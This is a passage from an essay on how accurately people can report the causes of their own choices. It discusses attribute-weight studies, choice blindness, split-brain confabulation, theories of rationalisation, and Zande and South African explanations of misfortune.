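In the last row, A earns 0.5 for being larger, while B earns 0.3 for its slightly better kitchen and 0.3 for being slightly quieter. The other three methods all favour A, so a researcher who saw only this choice would learn little about how the person had made it, which is why the task needed so many choices.

People are also inconsistent, so the models predict only how likely each choice is:

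*probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (value of A − value of B)))*

Here *b* stands for how consistently the person follows their own values. In the example, someone who uses the weighted sum would choose A 92% of the time if *b* were 10, but only 56% if it were 1.

For each participant, Morris and colleagues calculated which weights and which method best accounted for the 100 choices. They tested this procedure on simulated choosers whose weights and methods they knew. It identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly. The procedure therefore works when people use one of the six methods, though real people may use others.

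Only 40% of the participants used the weighted sum, though earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did. That assumption could make an accurate person look mistaken. Suppose someone chooses homes on size alone and says so. If a researcher fits a weighted sum to her choices, a few lapses of attention may by chance give small weights to the kitchen and the traffic. The researcher would then conclude that she had failed to mention two influences.

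### How accurate the choosers were

Morris and colleagues correlated each person's nine reported weights with that person's nine weights from the models. A correlation over nine pairs is imprecise, but the averages come from more than 200 people in each study.

| | Homes (1A) | Homes (1B) | Films (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Mean correlation | .80 | .86 | .57 |
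| Mean correlation without people who used one attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| Mean correlation for each person's top three attributes | .71 | .80 | .42 |
| People who identified their method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute and could get a perfect score just by naming it. The second row of correlations excludes such people, and the average is only slightly lower. The next row tests whether people merely knew which attributes they had ignored. They were still fairly accurate about the attributes that mattered most to them, although less so for films.

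People knew much less about how they had combined the attributes. They were about twice as likely to report a shortcut if they had used it as if they had not, and they identified their whole method far more often than the one in six that Morris and colleagues expected by chance. Still, more than half got at least part of it wrong. For example, a person could know that size had mattered far more to her than the kitchen but be mistaken about whether she had weighed the two against each other.

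Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues gave participants other tests and questionnaires, including some about how much insight they thought they had into themselves, but none predicted who would be accurate. So a person's confidence in her self-knowledge is a poor reason to believe her explanation.

### Observers who saw every choice

To test whether a common theory could explain these correlations, Morris and colleagues paired new participants, called observers, in Studies 3A and 3B with people who had already chosen homes or films. Each observer saw the 100 pairs, learned which option the other person had chosen, and had to press the same button. The observer then answered the same questions on that person's behalf. Unlike the original choosers, observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

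These observers were much better informed than Nisbett and Wilson's. They could use common beliefs about what people want in a home and correct them by watching what this person picked, but they still did worse than the choosers. The observers' average correlation was about .63 for homes and .32 for films, which was .17 and .25 lower than the choosers'. The choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the true weights as the observers' did for homes, and five times as much for films. The choosers were also 24–35% more likely to identify the correct method, but this advantage was less certain, and one measure of it was not statistically reliable for films.

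This is good evidence that the choosers were not just repeating a cultural template, because the observers had the same template and also had the record of choices. It is less clear that the choosers were observing their own thinking, since a woman who once rented a tiny flat and hated it may have known before her first choice that she would care about size.

Morris and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think it's unlikely to be the full explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves. Observers who resembled the chooser demographically were no better at guessing the weights, even though they might share some of the chooser's personal theories. I doubt the second finding settles much, since two women of the same age and background can easily disagree about how much a kitchen matters.

 

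Studies would be more informative if they also asked people for their weights before the first choice, as in Nisbett and Wilson's test for stockbrokers.

The observers also had, in principle, all the information they needed, because Morris and colleagues calculated the true weights from the same 100 choices that the observers watched. The choosers evidently had some other source of information, but a computer could work out the weights from the choices alone, which the human observers could not do.

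### What the experts expected

In Study 4, Morris and colleagues described the task with homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the experts predicted a correlation of .44 between reported and true weights, but the actual correlations were .80 and .86. Only three predicted .80, and none predicted higher. Senior faculty were the least accurate, predicting .32 on average. The experts were much more accurate about methods, predicting that 36% of people would correctly identify their own, which was almost exactly the actual figure.

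The experts' forecast of .44 was reasonable given the older research, since it was a little higher than the correlations Kraut and Lewis and MacCoun had found. The experts seem to have made the kind of mistake Nisbett and Wilson describe, applying a sensible theory to a case it did not fit.

### Why the newer result is different

Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, argue that people cannot access a large part of the mind, however hard they introspect. Some of their evidence concerns processes unlike choosing between two homes described in a table. For example, joggers say a hill is steeper when they have just finished a long run, yet they can still tilt a board to match its slope accurately. People could be unable to detect this effect of tiredness and still know how much they cared about the kitchen when choosing a home.

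Ericsson and Simon's account helps explain which causes people can report. In their view, thinking aloud gives the most direct evidence, because people put into words what they are attending to at that moment. Reports after the event depend on memory, and general questions after a long series of trials are especially risky. People remember little about individual trials, and practice can make their thinking so automatic that few steps are left to remember.

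By this standard, Morris and colleagues asked at a bad time, since their participants had just made 100 choices. But Ericsson and Simon note that people who knowingly follow the same procedure on every trial may be able to report it without remembering any particular trial. Someone who decides early on to look at size first and then check the traffic can remember that decision. Participants who had seven seconds to think and were told to notice how they were choosing had a good opportunity to form such a rule.

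If shoppers in the stockings study never paid attention to where a pair lay on the table, they could not remember its position influencing them and could only infer an answer. In the choice task, by contrast, participants had every attribute that the researchers later asked about in front of them 100 times. They also saw homes of different sizes on both quiet and busy streets, so they could make comparisons that readers of a single job application could not. Morris and colleagues also did not assume that everyone combined the attributes in the same way.

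It is unclear how much each of these differences contributed. MacCoun also used a series of cases with a few listed facts and analysed each student separately, yet his students had no reliable advantage over their observers. People may find it harder to explain why they like a person than why they prefer a home. Careful attention did not reliably help his students either, which is some reason to doubt that the similar instruction in the newer studies explains much of their result.

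### Influences that nobody listed

The choice task tests whether people know how much they were influenced by things they knew they were considering, not whether they would notice an influence outside the table, such as position, the hidden cause in the stocking study. Morris and colleagues randomised which option appeared on which side and excluded anyone who had chosen the same side in more than 80% of trials. These were sensible precautions for measuring the weights of the listed attributes. But if some of the remaining participants slightly preferred the option on the right, this would have appeared as inconsistency in the models, and no question let participants report it.

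Morris and colleagues propose an experiment that would address this gap. Other researchers have shown that subtle visual cues can alter choices of this kind. If people could accurately report how such a cue had changed their choices, their accuracy would be hard to explain by a shared theory, because they would have no reason to expect the effect.

The guided questions also named possible causes, so participants didn't have to think of them. People first described their choices in their own words, but the published analysis covers only their answers to the guided questions. A man who correctly rates traffic as a strong influence when asked about it might not have mentioned it unprompted. In ordinary conversation, people have to think of the possible causes themselves, and Nisbett and Wilson expected them to turn to the explanations their culture supplies when they do.

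Some errors in the method probably make people look less accurate than they are. The models assume that a person's weights stay the same throughout and that attributes do not interact, so they would misdescribe someone who cares about the kitchen only when the home is large. Morris and colleagues therefore regard their figures as lower bounds. But they excluded between 16% and 22% of the people recruited for the first three studies, many of whom may have been inattentive or confused by the questions, so the figures describe fairly careful participants. In a similar test on language models, researchers knew the true weights because they had installed them by fine-tuning, but with people they have to estimate them.

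People's reasons for choosing a home or a film are also rarely embarrassing, so they are easy to be honest about. Morris and colleagues point out that in social choices people may prefer not to know about their biases, or may know about them and keep quiet. Real choices also seldom come with a table of attributes, and an influence may be harder to notice when nobody has listed it.

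## Reasons given for choices that were never made

If someone explains a choice she did not make, a researcher can tell that something has gone wrong without estimating how much each influence mattered to her. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) created this situation with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. The experimenter held up photographs of two women and asked the participant to point to the face she found more attractive. He then laid the photographs face down and slid what appeared to be the chosen one across the table. She picked it up and explained her choice.

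In some rounds, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other photograph behind each photograph. He slid the copy behind the participant's choice across to her and covered the original with his sleeve, so she picked up the face she had just rejected. Only about two seconds had passed since she last saw the faces.

The 120 participants each saw 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter swapped the faces in three of them. Participants knew they would have to explain some of their choices, but not which ones. At the time, they noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed odd, then described the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the suspicious photographs. Even counting these late detections, participants caught at most 26% of the swaps. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when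 the two faces looked less alike. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice a swap "choice blindness".

Some explanations fitted only the photograph that the person was now holding. For example, someone who had pointed to a blonde woman might say that she had chosen her for her dark hair. Dark hair can't have been her reason for pointing to the blonde, though anyone who saw only the photograph in her hand could have suggested it. Other explanations, such as that the woman had a nice face, could have applied to either photograph. Still others fitted only the photograph originally chosen. Some people holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. The woman they had pointed to was smiling, but this doesn't prove that her smile was the reason they chose her.

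### Do invented reasons sound different?

If people normally remember why they chose a face, they should explain a real choice with more detail, confidence and warmth than a swapped one. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no such differences. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those explanations.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, examined 391 new explanations from 80 people in more detail. Of these, 228 were for real choices and 163 were for swapped choices where the participants had missed the swap. The experimenter encouraged some participants to keep talking for up to a minute, in case longer explanations revealed which choices were not their own. The researchers then compared the two sets of explanations on more than 30 features, including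 hedges, pauses, laughter and several signs that other researchers had found in lies. They also used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that estimates how similar texts are in meaning from the contexts in which their words usually appear.

Two differences in word use were significant, both in the longer explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words for real choices and 7.8% for swapped ones, while positive adjectives made up 4.7% for real choices and 3.7% for swapped ones. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 explanations, and neither would remain significant after the usual correction for running so many tests. The same analysis found more than 20 differences between men and women, so it was sensitive enough to detect some differences.

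In a commentary published with the 2006 paper, the neuroscientists James Moore and Patrick Haggard say the similarity between explanations of real choices and of choices never made implies that the same processes may produce both. If so, people may also invent their reasons for real choices. The experimenters replied more cautiously that their results suggest only that people may sometimes confabulate about some decisions. They would have preferred to find clear differences between the two kinds of explanation, because these could have helped researchers recognise a truthful report.

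Similar wording is poor evidence that two explanations are equally false. In research on lying, software that analyses wording tells liars from honest people only about 60–65% of the time, and untrained people do no better than chance, even though only the honest people believe what they are saying. People also have a limited number of things to say about a face, so a woman who really chose one for its eyes and a woman who is making up a reason may both say "nice eyes".

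People can arrive at a true explanation and a false one in the same way. Suppose Elsa has forgotten what attracted her, so she looks at the photograph for something attractive. If it shows the face she chose, she will probably notice the large eyes she liked a few seconds ago. If it shows the other face, she will find something else and be wrong. Choice blindness experiments show that people can give a convincing reason without remembering their choice, but they don't measure how often people's reasons for their real choices are false.

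### Did the participants care, or were they being polite?

Moore and Haggard object that the choice was unimportant, so participants may have found it easier to think of a new reason than to accept that their pointing had somehow produced the wrong face. They also suspect that some participants noticed the wrong face but did not like to say so.

Politeness is unlikely to explain much of the result. The researchers asked people who had reported nothing unusual whether they would notice if faces were swapped in an experiment, and 84% said they would. Many were astonished to learn that this had just happened to them.

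The choice of faces was trivial, but the effect also occurs with things people buy. For *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) asked supermarket shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas. They secretly switched the contents of the containers before the shoppers tasted or smelled their choice again and explained it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected fewer than half. The same group has since found the effect with moral and political attitudes.

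Participants may also change their minds. A participant who is handed the face she did not choose may come to like it. If she then praises its dark hair, she may be describing her present taste correctly, but she would still be wrong about why she had pointed to the blonde.

Moore and Haggard distinguish knowing what one is doing from knowing why. They cite an experiment in which surgeons electrically stimulated a part of the brain involved in preparing movements. At low currents, patients felt an urge to move before they had moved, so they can't have inferred the urge from watching themselves move. But Moore and Haggard think people work out their reasons for acting much as they work out why a tree fell down.

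People may not always be sure what they have chosen, either. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected the outcome they wanted if they had reached it by the wrong movement. The participants seem to have used their movement as evidence of their choice. In the card trick, this evidence was misleading because the photograph came from the side the participant had pointed to.

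### The chicken and the shovel

Choice blindness studies are valuable partly because their participants were healthy. The most famous invented reason, by contrast, came from a patient known as P.S., a teenager with severe epilepsy. Surgeons had cut his corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain, to stop his seizures from spreading. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe the case in *The Integrated Mind* (1978).

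Each half of the brain first receives what a person sees on the opposite side of centre. Gazzaniga and LeDoux briefly showed P.S. a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left. They then asked him to point to related pictures in a set he could see in full. His right hand, which the left half of the brain mainly controls, pointed to a chicken. His left hand pointed to a shovel, which goes with snow.

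In most people, including P.S., speech depends mainly on the left half of the brain, and the snow scene had not reached that half. When the researchers asked P.S. about his choices, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He stated this as fact. His explanation for choosing the chicken was right, but his explanation for the shovel was almost certainly wrong. Someone who had seen the claw but not the snow might well have explained both choices the same way.

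Gazzaniga found similar explanations in other tests. When he flashed the instruction "walk" to the right half of a patient's brain, the patient stood up and, when asked why, said he was going to get a Coke. Gazzaniga proposed that the left half of everyone's brain contains a system he called the interpreter, which continually makes sense of what the person does and feels.

This large claim rests on a few patients. Only a handful of those whom psychologists studied closely could understand language with the right half of the brain, and P.S. was unusual even among them because he could spell out answers with his left hand. Years of epilepsy may also have changed how these patients' brains worked. Surgeons have performed the full operation on relatively few people and now rarely do it, so researchers can't easily repeat the test on a large group.

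De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, conclude that split-brain surgery severely disrupts the integration of perception, but that patients seem to keep unified control of their actions in many respects. They consider the evidence insufficient to decide whether a patient has one consciousness or two. This weakens the popular view that the left brain is explaining the actions of a separate, silent mind. P.S. may have been one person who lacked a crucial piece of information about his own choice, though his explanation was mistaken on either view.

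People with brain damage do not always give a respectable reason for what they do. Moore and Haggard describe a patient who compulsively used whatever objects were in front of him, a condition called utilisation behaviour. Although he had just eaten, he peeled and ate an apple he thought belonged to the examiner. When the examiner pressed him for a reason, he answered, "Because it is here". This seems a fairly accurate account of the cause, although Moore and Haggard treat it as a rationalisation. An outsider would have been more likely to guess that he was hungry.

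### Where the content comes from

People took part of the content of these explanations from what they could see. Participants who praised dark hair could see dark hair in the photograph, and P.S. could see the shovel. They then used general knowledge to connect the object with the choice. P.S. could do this without a rule about how to explain himself, because he knew that chickens make a mess and that people clear it up with shovels.

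Convention could have helped participants decide what counts as a good reason. In the 2006 experiment, one participant holding a photograph of a face they had not chosen called the eyes big and beautiful and added that "it is often the eyes people look at". This sounds much like a cultural template. But another participant said the swapped face reminded them of a good friend, and a general belief about attractiveness could not have supplied that reason.

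These experiments did not vary culture, so they cannot isolate its contribution. People might mention eyes because faces draw everyone's attention to them, or because Swedes and Americans have learned to talk about faces in a similar way. Researchers could begin to separate these possibilities by swapping the same photographs in several countries and checking whether the invented reasons differ from country to country.

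### Why people produce such reasons

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed an explanation before these experiments. In his self-perception theory, which he set out in 1967 and developed in 1972, people learn their own attitudes partly by observing what they do and in what circumstances. When their feelings are weak or unclear, they rely on this most and are in much the same position as an outside observer. A participant who sees herself holding a photograph she supposedly chose can infer that she must have liked something about it.

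Bem supported his theory with a similar comparison between actors and observers. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task was enjoyable. The students who received $1 later rated the task more favourably than those who received $20. Bem described the situation to outsiders, and they guessed the same pattern, presumably because a man who praises a task for only $1 seems to mean it. As with Nisbett and Wilson's observers, the match does not prove that the students reached their answers in the same way as the outsiders.

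The philosopher Peter Carruthers agrees that people interpret themselves, but thinks they have more evidence to use. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people understand their own thoughts with the same mental faculty they use to understand other people, and that this faculty gives them no direct access to their judgments and decisions. But they can draw on what they see and feel, and on mental images and silent speech, which nobody else can observe. A woman who remembers thinking "what lovely eyes" therefore has better evidence about her choice than a bystander does.

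This theory fits both the errors of choice blindness and the fairly accurate reports that people gave after 100 choices between homes. People would do well when their private evidence is good, and badly when it is missing or when somebody has tampered with the public evidence. This flexibility also makes the theory hard to test, because whenever people explain themselves better than observers do, Carruthers can say they had more to interpret. Smith and Miller made a similar complaint, that Nisbett and Wilson could explain away any success.

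Bem and Carruthers describe how people might arrive at a reason. Fiery Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, asks why people would invent reasons and then believe them. He points out that habit, instinct and social norms guide much of what people do and often contain useful information that people have never put into words. By asking what beliefs and desires would have made an action sensible, people can extract this information and use it in later decisions.

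Suppose Nora always avoids a certain path at night because her parents taught her to. Asked why, she says the path is dangerous. If she was following a habit and had never thought about danger, her explanation gives the wrong cause. But the path may well be dangerous, and now that she has said so, she can warn a friend. This is why Cushman calls rationalisation a useful fiction.

The benefit depends on whether the action contained good information. Someone who rejects a job applicant out of prejudice and then decides that the applicant lacked confidence has drawn a false belief from the action. A participant in a choice-blindness study has even less to learn from, because she is explaining a choice she never made. Vogel and colleagues found that when people wrongly rejected an outcome they wanted, the mistake changed their later preferences. This fits Cushman's idea that people later use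 what they infer from their actions, but here the inference misled them.

### Asking people how they chose

All three accounts would have to accommodate people who can recall what really happened if someone helps them. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the card trick with 30 French students and planned to give each of them one guided interview about a swapped choice. They ended the experiment as soon as a student visibly noticed a swap, so some students never reached their interview. The interviewer handed over the photograph face down and asked the student to relive the moment of choosing, including hearing the question and seeing the two faces. The interviewer then asked what the student had looked at and what had happened next, but never asked why. The interviews lasted 17 to 45 minutes, and the student then turned the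 photograph over.

| | After an interview | Without an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the swap at once | 8 | 5 |
| Clearly identified it at the end of the experiment | 9 | 4 |
| Showed weaker signs of having noticed | 3 | 7 |
| Did not notice | 5 | 32 |
| Total swaps | 25 | 48 |

Students detected 80% of the swaps after an interview and 33% without one. (The totals vary slightly within the paper, which elsewhere gives 24 and 46.) The 33% is close to what the Swedish team had found when people could take their time, so the students were not unusually observant. The 80% is also impressive given the delay, since a face should be harder to remember after half an hour than after two seconds.

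But only 8 of the 20 detections after an interview were immediate. The others emerged at the end, when the interviewer asked about the experiment and revealed the trick. By then, the student and interviewer had discussed one photograph at great length, which made it an obvious suspect. Students could even describe the photograph they thought was false as the one the interviewer had asked so many questions about. If we count only immediate detections, the rates are 32% and 10%, which is still a threefold difference but is based on only 13 detections.

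The interviewer also performed the trick, and so knew which photographs were false. Petitmengin and colleagues considered using a second person but wanted to stay close to the original procedure. They argue that the interviewer never suggested what the faces looked like, and that readers can check this in the transcripts. But a transcript would not show an expectant pause or a meaningful look as the student turned over the card.

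The interview also made students recall the faces repeatedly, and Petitmengin and colleagues themselves attribute the higher detection rate to this practice. They then infer that the students' descriptions of how they chose were reliable too, which doesn't follow. Suppose Luc picked a dark-haired woman because her photograph was on the right, as the shoppers did with the stockings. After half an hour of picturing her, he would surely object to a photograph of a blonde, but he could still be unaware that position had influenced him.

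The students gave less conventional accounts after the interview. Without it, they mostly mentioned attractive features or a friendly impression, whereas after it they described laying one face over the other in their minds like tracing paper, or picturing a woman in the queue at a bakery. An outsider could hardly have guessed these details, but they could still be false. One student, Rodolphe, chose in two seconds. He later reported noticing the hair, skin, eyes and jaw, and wondering whether the light was natural or electric. He also said he had told himself that the second woman would need something special to compete with the first, but a few questions later he called this a reflex and said he had not put it into words. He may have been correcting a careless first answer, as the interview is meant to help people do, or inventing a better one.

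To test whether questions about choosing do more than improve memory for faces, researchers could secretly arrange the causes of people's choices, such as a preference for the photograph on the right. They could then interview one group about their choices and another, for the same length of time, only about what the faces looked like. If both groups noticed the swaps but only the first could identify the hidden cause, this would suggest that the questions about choosing had also helped people recognise why they chose as they did.

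## The collapsed granary: explanations of misfortune among the Azande and elsewhere

The experiments with stockings, job applicants and photographs took place in Europe and North America, but anthropologists had long been recording how people elsewhere explained what happened to them. The most famous case is that of the Azande, a farming people of central Africa. In *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events*, a chapter of his book about the Azande, the British anthropologist Evans-Pritchard (1937) describes how they explained accidents, illness and failure.

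One of his examples is a granary, a heavy structure of beams and clay on wooden supports. The Azande liked to sit underneath it in the heat of the day to talk or work. Termites eat the supports, so an old granary occasionally falls, sometimes injuring the people below. The Azande knew about the termites and knew that the victims had gone there for the shade, but they also said that witchcraft was responsible.

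Evans-Pritchard realised that the Azande used witchcraft to explain why the granary fell while these particular people were sitting under it, not why it fell at all. It could have fallen at any time in the past few years, when nobody was there. A European would say that termites brought down the granary, that the people were sheltering from the heat, and that the two events coincided by chance. The Azande believed that witchcraft connected the two events, and that without it the granary would have fallen when nobody was there or the people would have sat under it unharmed.

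The Azande therefore explained the collapse correctly and added a cause, witchcraft, that Evans-Pritchard considered imaginary. Anyone who knew their ideas could have predicted the appeal to witchcraft without seeing the accident, but would have had to look at the supports to find out about the termites. Evans-Pritchard says that he soon learned to apply the idea of witchcraft as spontaneously as they did.

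The Azande could also argue for their explanations. A boy cut his toe on a tree stump, and the cut festered. Evans-Pritchard told him that he had been careless. The boy agreed that witchcraft had not put the stump on the path, but said he had been watching for stumps as usual and would have seen this one if nobody had bewitched him. He added that cuts normally heal quickly, and this one had not. Comparing an unusual case with the usual ones is a sensible way to look for a cause, but he seems to have overlooked an ordinary difference: he could not keep dirt out of a cut on his toe.

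Evans-Pritchard's friend Kisanga, a skilled woodcarver, made a weaker argument. When one of his bowls split, he blamed jealous neighbours. Evans-Pritchard replied that people seemed to like him, and Kisanga held out the split bowl as proof that they did not. Like the insomniac who can always find some stress to blame, he was unlikely to meet a case that would change his mind. Evans-Pritchard describes similar reasoning about Zande rituals and oracles in passages quoted in *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970). If one failed, people could blame witchcraft, sorcery or a broken taboo, so a failure that counted against one belief confirmed another.

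### The second spear

The Azande described how the two kinds of cause fit together by calling witchcraft the second spear. When hunters killed an animal, they shared the meat between the first man to spear it and the second, and they regarded both as having killed it. Likewise, if an elephant killed a man, the elephant was the first spear and witchcraft the second.

In conversation, the Azande often mentioned only witchcraft as the cause. Evans-Pritchard gives the example of a man who hanged himself. A Zande might say that witchcraft had killed him. If asked how he died, the Zande would say that he had hanged himself from a tree, and if asked why, that he was angry with his brothers. If Evans-Pritchard then asked how witchcraft was involved, the Zande would answer that many people are angry with their brothers, and if they all killed themselves there would soon be nobody left.

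This is a good argument that anger was not enough to cause the suicide, but it doesn't show that witchcraft was the missing cause. A researcher who wrote down only the first answer would wrongly conclude that the Azande did not know why the man had died.

Evans-Pritchard thought people mentioned witchcraft because it was the cause they could do something about. They could not take revenge on termites, but they could ask an oracle who had bewitched the victims. Europeans also leave out causes that everyone takes for granted, as when a coroner doesn't mention gravity after a man falls off a roof.

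### Where witchcraft was no excuse

The Azande did not accept witchcraft as an explanation for everything. Someone caught lying, stealing or committing adultery could not plead that a witch had made him do it. Evans-Pritchard heard this excuse only once, from a Zande who had lied to him, and everyone present laughed.

The acceptable explanation of a death also depended on politics and law, even if the physical cause was a spear each time. If one Zande speared another to death, the killer's people executed him and did not look for a witch, because they already had someone to punish. If the killer came from another tribe, the victim's relatives or prince did look for one. If the king had ordered the man's execution, it was treason to say that witchcraft had killed him.

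People could also blame a broken taboo instead of witchcraft. If a man with leprosy had committed incest, they blamed the incest. But if he then died, his relatives wanted to avenge him, and they also blamed witchcraft, as a "second spear". They reasoned that the incest had given him leprosy but that he would have survived it if nobody had bewitched him.

The Azande blamed many small failures on incompetence. Parents scolded a girl who smashed her water pot, and nobody blamed witchcraft when a woman burned the porridge. If a pot cracked in the fire and the potter's neighbours found a pebble in the clay, they blamed the pebble. But according to Evans-Pritchard, the person who suffered the misfortune was likely to blame witchcraft even when others would not.

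In Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, actors and observers from one culture mostly gave the same explanation. The potter and his neighbours also shared a culture, but it offered two explanations for a cracked pot, and he blamed witchcraft while they blamed bad workmanship. He had an obvious motive, since blaming witchcraft protected his reputation. He may also have known more than they did, because he had kneaded the clay himself and could remember how carefully he had done it. If his memory was accurate, he was right to reject their explanation, though he still did not know why the pot had cracked.

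### Coincidence as an answer

It may seem that Europeans simply have no answer to the question the Azande asked. But to call something a coincidence is to make a claim, namely that the two events had no common cause, and in principle one can test it. Suppose, with invented figures, that people sit under a granary for 4 hours out of every 24 and that granaries are equally likely to fall at any hour. Then

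*expected share of collapses with people underneath = 4 / 24 = 1/6*

If 60 granaries fell, about 10 should fall while people were there. If the number were close to 10, chance would be enough to explain it. If it were 30, something other than chance would be linking the collapses to people's presence, but it need not be witchcraft, since people might lean on the supports.

But the woman whose brother sat under one of the ten would probably not be satisfied. The calculation shows how often such accidents happen, and she wants to know why it happened to him. In *Witchcraft and self craft*, Evens recalls that his former teacher, the anthropologist Max Gluckman, rang to cancel an appointment when his dentures broke. Gluckman asked why this had happened to him at just that time, and then wondered aloud why he would answer "chance" and not "witchcraft".

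Gluckman's second question suggests that "chance" is a cultural template too. He had learned that people put such accidents down to chance, but had not investigated whether this was true of his dentures. His answer was still more likely to be true than an explanation based on witchcraft, but less useful to someone hoping to act. The Royal Anthropological Institute's teaching note *Philosophy as* points out that people can do nothing about a misfortune they blame on luck, whereas they can look for a witch.

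### Winch's objection

Evans-Pritchard thought that the Azande reasoned logically from mistaken beliefs. The philosopher Peter Winch challenged this view in a 1964 essay. According to the blog post *Evans-Pritchard's mistake* (2014), the essay opens by critically examining Evans-Pritchard's remarks that there are obviously no witches. Winch objected that Evans-Pritchard had judged Zande beliefs by the standards of European science, although the Azande were not doing science. He was not trying to show that witches exist.

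His argument depends partly on contradictions that did not trouble the Azande. They held, for example, that people inherit witchcraft from a parent of the same sex. It seems to follow that if one man is a witch, so are all his male relatives in the same line, but the Azande did not draw this conclusion. Evans-Pritchard saw this as a failure to follow a theory through. In a passage quoted in *Synopsis of Winch*, Winch replies that Zande ideas of witchcraft are not a theory with which the Azande try to gain "a quasi-scientific understanding of the world". In his view, Europeans misunderstand these ideas when they press them to a conclusion for which the Azande have no use.

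If Winch is right, it makes little sense to ask whether a Zande's talk of witchcraft was faithful in the way a shopper's reasons might be, because its main purpose was not to name a hidden cause. It might be closer to asking "why him?" at a funeral. This would help explain why the Azande knew and cared so little about how witchcraft works. Evans-Pritchard found them fluent about farming and social events but hesitant about this, and the old men could tell him hardly more than the young.

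But some of Evans-Pritchard's examples fit Winch's view badly. Kisanga offered a split bowl as evidence against his neighbours. The boy argued that his cut should have healed. Hunters who found little game in mid-season might look for the witch responsible, hoping to catch more once he stopped. All of them treated witchcraft as something that affects what happens, so they were making a claim that could be false, whatever else they were doing.

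Critics have also worried about the argument's implications. *The Debate Over the Rationality of Magic*, a short teaching text, asks whether anyone who accepts the argument can still call a practice such as slavery wrong outside their own culture. *Understanding a Primitive Society*, a philosophical reply with the same title as Winch's essay, discusses the related claim that religion is a separate "language game", Wittgenstein's term for a use of language with its own rules, and so immune to outside criticism. The reply suggests that people have stretched the idea further than Wittgenstein would have allowed. One can follow Winch's advice to find out what people are doing with an explanation before judging it, and still judge its claims about termites or game.

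### How orderly was the system?

Evans-Pritchard admitted that no Zande would have stated the theory as he did. The Azande talked about particular buffaloes and falling trees, and he worked out the principles from dozens of cases. The neat distinction between what physical causes explain and what witchcraft explains is therefore partly his own work.

Geschiere, in *Rereading Witchcraft, oracles, and magic among the Azande, fifty-five years later*, still admires Evans-Pritchard's book but finds its picture surprisingly orderly. Evans-Pritchard presents witchcraft and oracles as a system that explained events and kept Zande society in order, whereas more recent studies of witchcraft emphasise uncertainty and disorder. Geschiere connects the difference with the time when Evans-Pritchard was writing, when anthropologists wanted to show prejudiced Western readers that other cultures were coherent.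 An author with this aim would naturally give more space to the cases that fit together, though that doesn't make them untrue.

The beliefs have also changed, so a Zande today may well answer the same question about a misfortune differently from his great-grandfather. Braak, in *Witchcraft, disputes, and trials among the Azande (2014–2016)*, reports that *mangu*, the kind of witchcraft Evans-Pritchard wrote about, has disappeared among the Azande of South Sudan, while other kinds keep arising, some of them used for self-protection as well as attack. The poison oracle, in which the Azande gave poison to a chicken and took their answer from its effect, has gone too. According to *Deaths by guns will never outnumber magic*, they now use a neighbouring people's oracle, in which the operator cuts the chicken's throat and reads the answer from where and how it dies.

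### AIDS in South Africa

An anthropologist's examples can't show how many people combine physical and supernatural causes, or at what age they learn to. The psychologists Cristine Legare and Susan Gelman investigated both questions in a 2008 paper on explanations of AIDS. AIDS is a useful test case because scientists know its cause. *The Coexistence of Natural and Supernatural Explanations Across Cultures and Development* (Legare, Evans and colleagues, 2012) describes the research.

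In two studies, 366 children and adults from two Sesotho-speaking communities in South Africa heard stories about people with AIDS. After each story, they could accept or reject several explanations, some biological and some involving witchcraft. They could accept both kinds, so nobody had to choose between them. Every age group accepted biological explanations at high rates. The following percentages accepted witchcraft for at least one story:

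| Age | Accepted witchcraft at least once |
|---|---|
| 5 | 47% |
| 7 | 59% |
| 11 | 47% |
| 15 | 34% |
| Adults | 100% |

If supernatural explanations came from ignorance of biology, they should have become rarer with age. They did become rarer between 7 and 15, which Legare and Gelman attribute to AIDS lessons at school, but every adult accepted at least one supernatural explanation. Legare and Gelman suggest that the influence of the lessons fades after people leave school. They may be right, but they compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grew up. Many of the adults, being from an older generation, may never have had such lessons.

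The 100% is also less dramatic than it looks, because one acceptance was enough. Suppose an adult has a 30% chance of accepting witchcraft for any one story and hears six of them. The chance that she accepts it at least once is

*1 − 0.7⁶ = 0.88*

So nearly nine in ten such adults would count, although each would reject witchcraft for most of the stories. But the same measure applied to the children, so it can't by itself explain the difference between 34% and 100%.

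In a third study, adolescents and adults explained cases of AIDS in their own words. The researchers varied whether a story suggested a biological cause, witchcraft, both or neither. People usually gave biological explanations when the story suggested neither. They mostly gave witchcraft explanations when the sick person in the story had been ungenerous or others were jealous of him, because people in these communities believe that stinginess and jealousy can lead to attacks by witches. The participants evidently knew both templates, and the details of the story influenced which one they used.

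Legare and colleagues distinguish three ways in which people combined the two.

| Type of combination | Example | Gave one at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Target-dependent: each explains something different | Witchcraft causes another disease that looks like AIDS | 26% |
| Synthetic: both play a part, but nobody says how | Witchcraft and unprotected sex caused it together | 57% |
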